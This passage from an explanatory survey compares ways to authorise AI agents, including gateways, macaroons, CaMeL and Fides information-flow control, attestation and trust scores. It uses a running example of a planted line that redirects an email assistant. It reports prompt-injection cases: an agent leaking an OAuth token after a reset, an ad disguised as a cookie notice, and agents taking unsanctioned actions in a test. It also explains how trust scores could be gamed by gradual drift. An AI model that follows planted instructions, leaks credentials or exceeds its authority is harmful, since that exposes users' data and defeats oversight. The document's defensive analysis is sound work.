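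Checks on tool calls also work poorly for agents that operate a browser. Progent's rules cannot be used to determine what a click on a screen will do. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, a system that intercepts the browser's web requests instead. It may be able to find Bob's address in the request that a click on "send" produces. Another system, AgentBound, restricts what the programs behind MCP tools can do. Both cover routes that a check on tool calls may miss, but someone has to translate Maria's wishes into rules about web requests or program permissions.

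The mail service's own check is the hardest to avoid, since every message from Maria's account passes through it. But it cannot prevent the assistant from uploading the summary somewhere else, and someone still has to supply the limits of her task. A company could check requests against the task's rules at a gateway and have its mail service refuse any agent request that bypassed the gateway.

### Delay and lost tasks

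Applying fixed rules takes almost no time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a model call. The 0.03 milliseconds is too short to include a network trip to another machine. The Open Agent Passport, a rival system that looks up its rules in a cloud registry, has a reported median of 53 milliseconds, still much less than a model call. Progent's checks are similarly simple, but each policy update requires further calls to a language model. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time these calls add.

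Refusing legitimate requests can be a more serious problem. In Kodathala's banking test, when there was no attack, the gateway reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models because its list of known payees blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. When the tasks also contained planted instructions, the gateway reduced one model's completion rate from 60% to 40%. Neither model had fallen for an attack without the gateway, and Kodathala accepts that the gateway was a net loss on these tasks.

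Policies written for each task should avoid some of these refusals, because when a user asks to pay a new supplier, the policy for that task can include the supplier on its list. Shi and colleagues report that Progent had little or no effect on how often agents completed ordinary tasks.

### Routes around the gateway

A gateway provides no protection if the assistant has another way to send the message. Kodathala found this when testing two agent products with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. By Anderson's standard, the built-in tools had become part of the security mechanism but met none of its requirements.

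Kodathala offers three remedies. A program can inspect the agent's settings and warn about overlapping tools. The company can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. Credential brokering can leave the agent with no lasting credentials to use outside the gateway. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter form of brokering called SUDP, in which the user approves a precise description of one operation, and a custodian holding the credentials performs only that operation.

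Brokering works well for services that require a login, since an assistant without the mail token gains little by contacting the mail service directly. It does less to protect records the assistant has already read. The assistant could post them on a site that accepts anonymous uploads, so the company needs the network restriction too. Neither measure fits an agent that works in Maria's own browser, because her session cookies are already there and she needs the browser to reach the rest of the web.

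### One component with all the keys

A gateway that holds everyone's credentials is an attractive target for attackers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users depend on, because a flaw in one can harm everyone. aiAuthZ's gateway holds the users' signing keys, the secrets for outside services, the policies and the master key that encrypts its records.

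Kodathala cites a 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a package that routes calls to language models, as evidence of the dangers surrounding agents. People downloaded versions with a back door about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway that holds their keys for several model providers, so the attack also supports this objection.

Supporters can reply that the secrets have to be somewhere, and without a gateway they are on the machines where agents read documents from strangers. A gateway doesn't have to follow instructions written in ordinary language, so it can be much simpler than an agent and easier to test. This is a good argument for moving the secrets, but current gateways are far from the small, fully tested mechanism that Anderson wanted. aiAuthZ passes its 58 tests, but passing them can't prove that it has no flaws, and it relies on a web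 framework, a database and third-party cryptographic code.

A company can reduce the damage from a break-in by running separate gateways for different departments and giving each one short-lived tokens instead of passwords. It also has to decide whether requests should stop or go through unchecked when a gateway fails. Stopping them also stops every agent that depends on the gateway, while letting them through gives an attacker a reason to make it fail.

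The shared keys also weaken the gateway's records as evidence. Because aiAuthZ holds the same key as Maria, it could produce a valid instruction in her name. Its log may satisfy her employer, but it cannot prove to an outsider who distrusts the employer that Maria gave the instruction. A signature from a private key that only she holds would be better evidence, but it would add keys to manage and slow down checks.

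### Someone has to write the rules

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* warned that people make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protection into a very different language. Maria thinks of her task as sending a summary to Alice, but the gateway's rules have to be written as conditions on `to`, `cc` and `bcc`. A company could employ someone to write such rules for its regular procedures, but not for every request its employees make.

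Progent uses a language model for most of this work and has people approve policy expansions. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. Because this is a share of updates, not tasks, it doesn't show how often Maria would have to answer a question.

When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues assumed, however, that this person was security-conscious and would always reject a malicious address, so ordinary users may do worse. In Kodathala's banking test, the attacker's account resembled a real payee's. Maria could easily approve an address for Bob that looked like one at a partner firm.

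Permanent rules can relieve users of some decisions. Progent lets a company set rules that no policy for a single task can override, such as a ban on sending records to anyone outside its partner firms. Bob may work for a partner firm, in which case the ban wouldn't cover him, so the policy for Maria's task still has to exclude him. If a proposed change to that policy would allow him as a recipient, the solver can detect that a recipient was added, but it can't determine whether the name came from Maria or from the document.

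## The view that permission should follow the task and the data

To determine whether Bob's name came from Maria or from the document, a system has to record the source of each piece of data as the assistant reads it. Supporters of a fourth view want such records because they think the agent's identity is the wrong thing to check, since the same genuine assistant sends both Alice's copy and Bob's. They would attach restrictions to the data that apply wherever the assistant moves it. They would also replace broad logins with narrow, unforgeable permissions, each for one object or one act.

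### Capabilities

Most services identify the requester and check an access list for what that requester may do. A capability, which Hardy preferred, is a reference that already carries the permission, so whoever holds it can use the resource. Unix has elements of both. A path such as `/etc/passwd` only names a file, so the system checks the file's access list when a program asks to open it. If the check succeeds, the program receives a file descriptor, a number that points to an entry in the operating system's memory. The entry records which file the program opened and whether it may read or write. The program can use the entry but can't alter it.

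Hardy's compiler would not have overwritten the billing records if users had been required to supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. Maria's assistant could likewise hold one capability for the approved records and another for writing to Alice. The line in the document would then give the assistant Bob's address but not permission to write to him.

### Narrowing a token

File descriptors work because one operating system protects them. Between companies, cryptography has to provide that protection. Researchers mostly at Google published a design in 2014 for tokens called macaroons. Any holder of a macaroon can restrict it further without contacting the issuing service, which engineers call attenuation.

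Macaroons use a keyed hash, written *H* below, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Only the mail service has the first key, *k*.

```
Restriction                        Code
send mail                          c0 = H(k,  "send mail")
only to alice@partner.example      c1 = H(c0, "only to alice@partner.example")
only this summary, before 17:00    c2 = H(c1, "only this summary, before 17:00")
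```

1. The mail service gives Maria's software a token with the text "send mail" and the code c0.
2. Before the assistant reads anything, Maria's software adds Alice's address and uses c0 as the key to compute c1. It gives the assistant the longer text and c1, but keeps c0 to itself.
3. When the summary is ready, the assistant adds a fingerprint of its text and the deadline, computes c2, and hands the token to a program that delivers mail.
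4. The mail service starts from *k* and recomputes the codes in order. If the last one matches c2, it checks the message against every restriction.

The delivery program could add another restriction, because that takes only c2. It would need c1 to remove the deadline, and it cannot derive c1 from c2. If it just deleted the words, the code the service calculates would no longer match.

This protection depends on who held the earlier versions of the token. The assistant still has c1, so it could write to Alice again after 17:00. If it had received c0, the line about Bob could have led it to use that broader token. Maria's software therefore has to narrow the token before anything untrustworthy can reach the assistant. Someone also has to choose the restrictions correctly. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that gives agents macaroons but selects their scope by how close it is in meaning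 to the task. The cryptography stops a later holder from widening that scope, even if the original choice was poor.

### A mandate for one purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. In its first version, a mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy. If Maria is present at the checkout, the shop fixes the items and the price, and she signs that cart with a key on her device. The agent can't use her signature for another item or a higher price. If she will be away, she signs a description of what she wants in advance, including limits such as a maximum price and an expiry time, and the agent may complete a purchase that fits. The protocol also includes a way to tell the card network that an agent took part.

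A mandate is better evidence than a macaroon in a dispute because a shop or bank can check Maria's signature with her public key, whereas checking a macaroon requires the issuer's secret key. But the signature proves less when she signed only a description of what she wanted. If she authorised "running shoes under $100", text on a product page could steer the agent to a poor pair at $99, and the purchase would still satisfy her mandate.

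### Two labels for every piece of data

A token limited to Alice doesn't control what the message contains, and it doesn't establish how Alice's name got into the token. Information-flow control addresses both problems by labelling data and carrying the labels along as a program processes it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this technique, which dates from the 1970s, to agents at Microsoft. They use two labels:

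- An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, which determines how far it may influence actions.
- A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is trusted only if both sources were trusted, and its permitted readers are those whom both sources allow:

*readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

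Suppose Maria, her manager and Alice may read the project records, but only Maria and her manager may read the price list. Then only Maria and her manager may read a summary that draws on both, however the model words it.

Before the assistant sends a message, software outside the model can apply two rules. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must come from trusted data, and every recipient must be a permitted reader of the contents. For Maria's task, the rules work out like this:

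| Part of the message | Where it came from | Integrity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the decision to send | Maria's request | trusted | allow |
| Alice as recipient | Maria's request and the company directory | trusted | allow |
| Bob as recipient | the retrieved document | untrusted | refuse |
| the text of the summary | the records and the document | untrusted | allow, if Alice may read it |

The agent may therefore use the document to write the summary, but not to decide who receives it. Costa and colleagues give almost the same rule for a messaging tool.

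The planted line can still distort the summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a commentary from the security company SentinelAI, adds that a summary can pass a hidden instruction on to its human reader. If the summary includes a request to copy Bob, Alice might forward him the message herself.

The company also has to decide how strictly to apply the rule about readers. It could treat a request from Maria as a deliberate release, which would let her send Alice a file that lists only colleagues as readers. But if that file included the price list, the prices would go out too. Enforcing both rules prevents this, but it also blocks Alice's copy until someone with the authority adds her as a reader.

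Labels quickly become too restrictive for an ordinary agent. Its model reads everything in one context, so a single untrusted document makes all its later decisions untrusted. After reading the document, Maria's assistant would be unable to write even to Alice. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, are designed to avoid this by keeping the document away from the model that makes the decisions.

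### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, comes from Google DeepMind. It builds on a design with two models that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads Maria's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For her task, the program would find the records, summarise them and send the result to Alice.
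2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results as variables, which the privileged model never reads.
3. When the program needs to interpret text, it calls a quarantined model. This model reads the documents but has no tools, and its answer becomes another variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and are unlike the tokens above.
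5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, and the interpreter either makes the call or refuses it.

The line about Bob reaches only the quarantined model, which may return a bad summary but cannot add a second message to a program that already exists.

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for Progent. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of tasks there, but this figure is second-hand and later runs have not matched it. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no successful attacks and 30% of tasks completed.

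In the largest rerun, many models could not reliably write the program that CaMeL needs, which explains part of the shortfall. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran CaMeL on 15 models whose weights anyone can download, 13 of them small, and one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for the same models undefended, and used more than three times as much text per task. Attackers succeeded in 20 of 13,935 attempts, and 17 of those successes involved a single model. All three reruns come from teams promoting rival designs, which had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, but their results agree closely.

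*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, tested five models on professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests ran without security policies, so these figures measure the loss from CaMeL's separation of its two models and leave out any tasks that the policies would have blocked.

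The same two models also needed less protection. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of cases, against Fable 5 in 1.5%, and against GPT-5.5 in none. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this benchmark uses fixed attacks, and that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every leading model in a large test. The case for using CaMeL with current models therefore depends mostly on attacks that AgentDojo does not contain.

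### Fides

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its whole program in advance, but the planning model in Fides, Costa and colleagues' system, can choose one step at a time. When a tool returns something untrusted, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model process it.

The planner can also open the variable and read the contents, but its later decisions then count as untrusted under the rules. Often the planner needs only the answer to a limited question. If Maria asks the assistant to schedule any meeting that her latest emails request, the isolated model can answer yes or no to whether they contain such a request. An attacker can influence that answer, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to write to Bob.

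Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, pairing each task with every planted instruction in the same simulated workplace or service. The attack text named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. An ordinary planner without rules allowed 152 attacks to succeed. Fides allowed 21 with its rules off, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions it found there. With Fides's rules on, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and judged that none was a real breach.

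The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary planner, no rules | Ordinary planner, with rules | Fides, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both follow the rules (the last two columns). An ordinary planner without rules completes about 84% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 50% for Fides. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before acting, narrowed the gap because it handled variables better. In the travel tasks, for example, Fides completed 68% with o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

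### Counting approvals as well as tasks

Much of the same Microsoft team later argued that this comparison is unfair to Fides (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). Many products already ask for a person's approval before every consequential action, so an undefended agent that completes 84% of its tasks may be interrupting its user throughout. In their tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Fides completed a similar share but needed about 19 approvals, because it asked only when an action broke a rule.

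Their system, Prudentia, adds a planner that is given the rules and designed to stay within them. With o3-mini, it completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for Fides and 24% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, it needed 19 approvals, compared with 37 for Fides, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Prudentia can also ask Maria to endorse a document, and then it trusts the contents. If an email lists ten jobs, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort but makes her one decision more dangerous. If she endorsed the document without noticing the line about Bob, Prudentia would trust a line that its labels had marked as untrusted. The experiments don't measure this risk, because they assume that people approve harmless requests and stop harmful ones.

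### Services that accept only ordinary tokens

An outside mail provider may not recognise an "only to Alice" restriction in a macaroon, just as it may not recognise one in a detailed OAuth token. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol standardise only coarse scopes.

Supporters can reply that the provider doesn't have to recognise the restriction. CaMeL and Fides check each call before it leaves Maria's side, and the mail service receives an ordinary request with an ordinary token. They act as gateways that also track where each argument came from, which the previous view's call-level rules don't do. This answers the objection for a company that builds or chooses its own agents. The provider still can't tell whether anyone made the checks, and a thief who copies the token can bypass them.

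### Getting the labels right

The perfect results above assume correct labels. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. If one attack hid text in the body of an email, they treated every email body as untrusted. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it might, for example, trust its staff directory without realising that any employee can edit the entries.

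Reader lists can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely. The usual solution is to treat data as untrusted and private until evidence shows otherwise. This makes mistakes safer but blocks more legitimate work. In one AgentDojo task, Fides failed to find a password-reset link because its labels didn't separate trusted senders from strangers.

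CapLite, a system by Xu and colleagues, avoids most of this labelling with a simpler rule. It carries out a write only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. If Maria wrote only "Alice" and the assistant had to look up the address, CapLite would ask her to confirm it. In tests with 15 models, none of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. It also doesn't restrict the text of a message.

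Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which three agents, each protected by CaMeL, had to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted request to email a copy to Ruth. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted request, into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and wrote a program that emailed Ruth. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, and completion of the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

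### When outside text has to decide

Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Maria might ask the assistant to send the summary to everyone the document names as a reviewer. If it names Bob, he should get a copy, even though his name comes from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues count about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as depending on outside data in this way, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

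Limited answers and endorsement both help here. A planner can also write branches in advance, such as one for a document that names reviewers and one for a document that doesn't. An attacker then can't add a new action but might still make the agent take the wrong branch.

This is a serious problem for agents that operate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having it plan for many possible screens. They then attacked the adapted system by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. A policy could hardly have helped, because a click at given coordinates, unlike a request to send mail, has no fixed meaning. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading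 models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

Supporters can fall back on having the agent ask the user whenever an action has to depend on outside text. That is reasonable for a list of reviewers, which Maria can read in a few seconds, but less reasonable for an agent that makes hundreds of clicks.

Labels and capabilities don't protect Maria from mistakes that no attacker caused. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misread its user's intentions even when all the data is trusted. If Maria's software put the wrong Alice's address in the token, every later check would still pass. The risk depends on how often the assistant makes such mistakes.

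## The view that trust should vary with evidence about the agent

On a fifth view, experience with an agent should help determine what it may do. A company that has run an assistant for several months, for example, has some idea of how often the assistant makes mistakes. Supporters compare an agent to a new employee, who starts with limited access, gains more with a good record, and loses some when warning signs appear.

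Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a blog post from an industry group, takes the comparison literally and gives agents job titles. For Maria's assistant, the four levels would work roughly like this:

| Level | What the assistant could do with the summary | Conditions for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Write it for Maria to read | At least two weeks |
| Junior | Draft the email, which goes out only if Maria approves | Four weeks, with more than 95% of its recommendations accepted |
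| Senior | Send the email and notify Maria afterwards | Eight weeks without a critical incident |
| Principal | Send mail without routine oversight and refer unusual cases to a person | None, but a significant incident leads to automatic demotion |

Each promotion also requires security checks and the approval of named managers. But adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, is required only for Principal. A Senior assistant could therefore send mail before anyone had tried planting instructions in its documents, and Maria would learn about Bob's copy after he had it. The post's one example is an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent reached Junior. That agent never acted without approval, so the example provides no evidence about the higher levels.

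Designs based on this view use evidence about what software is running, how the agent has behaved, and how much harm its next action could do.

### Checking what is running

Attestation produces evidence of what a machine is running, which others can compare with an approved version. Workload identity already covers the program, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model and its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives the model. Someone could replace either without changing the agent's key or certificate.

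Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe a design for agents that send requests to other organisations. If Maria's assistant contacted an agent at Alice's firm, it would work as follows:

1. The two firms exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities, the services that vouch for their agents. They don't need a shared authority above them.
2. The authority at Maria's company gives the assistant an identity token listing its approved model, its approved tools and a fingerprint of its approved system prompt.
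3. Each request carries a signed report of what the assistant is running now.
4. A proxy at Alice's firm checks the assistant's identity and compares the report with the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.
5. If they match, software at Alice's firm checks each action against that firm's own rules and logs the ones it allows.

Alice's firm compares the report with the list of approved software, but both come from Maria's side. The firm can detect an unauthorised change, but a match doesn't show that the approved model is good. An attacker who controls the machine running the assistant could also falsify the report.

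Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five agent models. Without ATI, the simulation stopped 43% of attacks, mostly because the models refused to cooperate. With all the checks on, it stopped 84%. The average conceals large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Changing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
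| Replacing a tool with a harmful version | 79% | 100% |
| Telling another organisation to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

Attestation gave no protection against prompt injection because a hidden instruction leaves the model, tools and system prompt unchanged. The line about Bob would pass attestation for the same reason. Resistance varied widely between models. Two of the five never resisted the injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. A service that can identify the calling model could therefore take more care with the weak ones.

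These results support the idea more than the finished product. The simulation ran in a single process and compared the values directly, without signed reports. The agents used small or old models such as GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI as without it. But one of ATI's rules blocks any request from another organisation that would write data, so that rule would also stop Maria's assistant from uploading the summary to a portal at Alice's firm.

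*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of relying on the host's claims. These proofs let a program show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing private data. The agent proves that it is running its registered program and that its registered owner activated it. This is stronger evidence of what is running, but the registered program can still read the document and write to Bob.

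### Turning conduct into a score

AgentCap is a gateway that issues a short-lived permission for each tool call. It also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every agent, and Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, give the rule for updating it. If *t* is the current score, the new score *t′* is:

*after a normal outcome: t′ = t + r(1 − t)*

*after an anomaly: t′ = t(1 − d)*

By default, an agent's score starts at 0.8, with *r* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.3. An anomaly is either a request that the gateway refuses or a completed call that the company's own systems label as anomalous. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write permission after the second anomaly, and after the third the gateway revokes all its permissions and sandboxes it.

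The score falls much faster than it recovers. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, so one anomaly blocks new payments until the agent has 79 normal outcomes in a row. A long clean record helps only a little, since an agent with a perfect score of 1 reaches the sandbox after four anomalies instead of three.

The score also depends on someone noticing the anomalies. If the gateway refuses Bob's copy, another rule has already protected the summary, and the lower score affects only later requests. If no rule covers Bob and nobody labels the message as anomalous, the disclosure counts as a normal outcome and raises the assistant's score. An outsider could use the score to disable the assistant by sending three documents that each lead it to attempt a forbidden call.

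AgentCap reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 33% to zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But it also checks where recipients and other sensitive arguments came from, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the checks.

Scoring rules can miss a gradual decline. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that calculates an agent's readiness from three other estimates:

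*readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk*

The policy converts readiness into one of six levels of authority. An agent moves up a level only after three consecutive readings comfortably above its current one, but it can lose authority immediately if readiness drops by more than 0.10 in one step. When conditions worsened suddenly, the simulated agents had too much authority for an average of 0.8 time steps out of 20. When the same decline took between 5 and 20 steps, they had too much for 15.9 to 18.9 steps, because few single drops were large enough to trigger a cut. A rule that raised and lowered authority equally slowly reduced this to about 10 steps. An assistant that disclosed slightly more each day could exploit this weakness.

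### How much harm the next action could do

A service can also judge the action without judging the agent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the mismatch between trust and authorisation in agents, rates each action for the confidentiality of the data, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The highest rating becomes the risk:

*risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)*

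The action may go ahead only if its risk is within the system's current level of trust. Sending the summary to Bob gets the same high risk score as sending it to Alice, because in both cases the records are confidential and nobody can recall the email. This kind of evidence can therefore justify asking Maria before any summary leaves the company, but it can't determine which recipient she wanted. It works even if nobody has noticed an attack, which is its advantage.

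### One harmful action in 10,000

Detecting warning signs is difficult partly because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
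| Harmless actions | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| Total | 100.98 | 9,899.02 | 10,000 |

The detector judges 99% of actions correctly, but only about one of its roughly 101 alarms is correct, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

If every alarm revoked an agent's access, the company would interrupt about 100 legitimate tasks a day to stop one harmful action. Using a trust score reduces these interruptions but doesn't eliminate them. If a detector mislabelled 1% of a harmless agent's actions, the agent's AgentCap score would average about 0.77 in the long run under the default settings, even if the gateway never sandboxed the agent. That is below the 0.8 needed for a payment.

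A step-up check is less disruptive because it pauses only the suspicious action and asks for further evidence, such as Maria's confirmation of the recipient. A false alarm then takes her only a few seconds to clear, and the company's staff answer about 101 questions a day instead of 10,000. They should answer yes to about 100 of the 101, so they may still approve carelessly. The check also has to happen before the message is sent.

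The company can raise the share of alarms that are correct by running the detector only on high-risk actions. If 500 of the 10,000 actions send confidential material outside the company, and the harmful one is among them, checking only those 500 produces about six alarms a day, one of them correct.

Repeated alarms are also stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose one run in 10,000 is compromised and the detector is equally accurate on every action. If the first action triggers an alarm, the chance that the run is compromised is about 1%. It rises to about 50% after two alarms in a row and 99% after three. This supports waiting for several anomalies before revoking access, as AgentCap does, but only if the detector's mistakes are independent, which they often won't be. If Maria asks the assistant to write to ten new suppliers, that one unusual but legitimate task could trigger ten alarms.

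### Whether a good record lasts

The comparison with an employee assumes that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Tests by the identity company Okta, described in *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), give reasons to doubt this. Okta tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with several underlying models.

In one test, the tester played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account through which the owner controlled the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tester asked the agent to show an OAuth token in a window on the owner's computer but not in Telegram, saying that would be a security risk, and the agent agreed with this reasoning. The tester then reset the agent, erasing the conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted the screenshot in Telegram with the token visible. In another test, an agent disclosed a Gmail token and immediately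 warned that the owner should revoke it.

A score stored outside the agent would survive a reset, but it might well have been high before the screenshot, since the agent had seemed careful until then. An agent that behaves well in one situation may also not behave well in another. The security company Varonis found that its OpenClaw agent blocked malicious links and apps but gave out sensitive access when a request seemed urgent, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*. Okta's tests show that agents can fail but don't measure how often, and Okta sells the kind of controls that Kirk and Daly recommend.

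Red-teaming competitions, in which people try to make systems fail, provide larger samples. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

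The competition partly supports the view. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts, and the ranking of the models stayed largely stable, so a model's record under attack is some guide to how it will do against similar attacks.

But a low failure rate is hard to distinguish from perfect safety. An agent that gives in to 0.5% of hostile documents has about a 61% chance of reading 100 of them without a failure. It could also pass the 98% threshold for responsible behaviour at which *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a proposed protocol for agents, suggests extending trust. Most agents encounter far fewer than 100 attacks in ordinary work. If Maria's assistant has spent a month reading honest documents, its record is little evidence of how it would treat a hostile one. Concealed attacks make the record even less reliable, because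 Maria may approve of work whose harmful side effects she never saw.

Dziemian and colleagues caution that their rates are not estimates of real-world risk. Unlike typical real attackers, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They also put more effort into some models than others.

An agent with a good security record can still fail against a stronger attacker. In a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a selected set of attacks broke most models in nearly every scenario within ten tries. By June 2026, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* had reported no successes in 40 attempts to reproduce well-known attacks on leading models, though it attributed this partly to the wording of the attacks. That November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin,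 Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a sufficiently capable automated attacker could reliably trick models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. Agents can also exceed their authority without reading a hostile document. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test with some safety filters switched off.

Agents also differ from employees in ways that make their records less useful. A developer can replace an agent's model overnight, so a record should apply only to the version that earned it. Attestation shows when the version has changed. A company may also run hundreds of copies of one agent, and an attack that works on one may work on many others. In the 2026 competition, one attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

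### A maximum that the score cannot raise

The main objection to this view is that one hostile document can immediately change how a well-behaved agent acts. A trust score built over months will still be high when the assistant reads the line about Bob, and the assistant needs only one call to send the message. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) proposes that scores decay so that past good behaviour cannot hide a current attack indefinitely, but even fast decay would be too slow to prevent that call.

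A supporter can answer that a score should only ever reduce a fixed maximum of authority. The rule for combining permissions would then have a fourth part:

*effective permission = user's rights ∩ grant ∩ organisation's policy ∩ actions the score allows*

Including another set in an intersection can remove actions but never add any. If Maria's grant names only Alice, a perfect score cannot add Bob. In AgentCap, too, a high score cannot create a permission that the policy lacks.

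This is a good answer when the maximum is narrow. The assistant could start by asking Maria to confirm each message to Alice, and later send them without asking. If a document misled the assistant, it still couldn't send Bob anything. Its record would affect how often it interrupted Maria, but not who could receive the summary.

The answer is weaker when the maximum is broad. Suppose the assistant may write to anyone at a partner firm, and Bob works at one. Maria sees his name before the message goes out while the assistant is a Junior, but not after it is promoted to Senior for its good record. The maximum is the same, but the check that would have caught the mistake is gone. A company should therefore drop such a check only for actions whose worst outcome it could accept if the agent had just been misled.

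Within those limits, scores are most useful against harm that takes many steps. If the assistant began copying Maria's whole mailbox, a falling score could cut off its access before it finished, and the company could separately decide whether to warn other agents the assistant had instructed. A single email to Bob would be sent before the score could fall, so whether he receives a copy depends on the maximum, which someone may have to set before the assistant has decided how to do the task.

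## Can permissions be set before the agent has chosen its plan?

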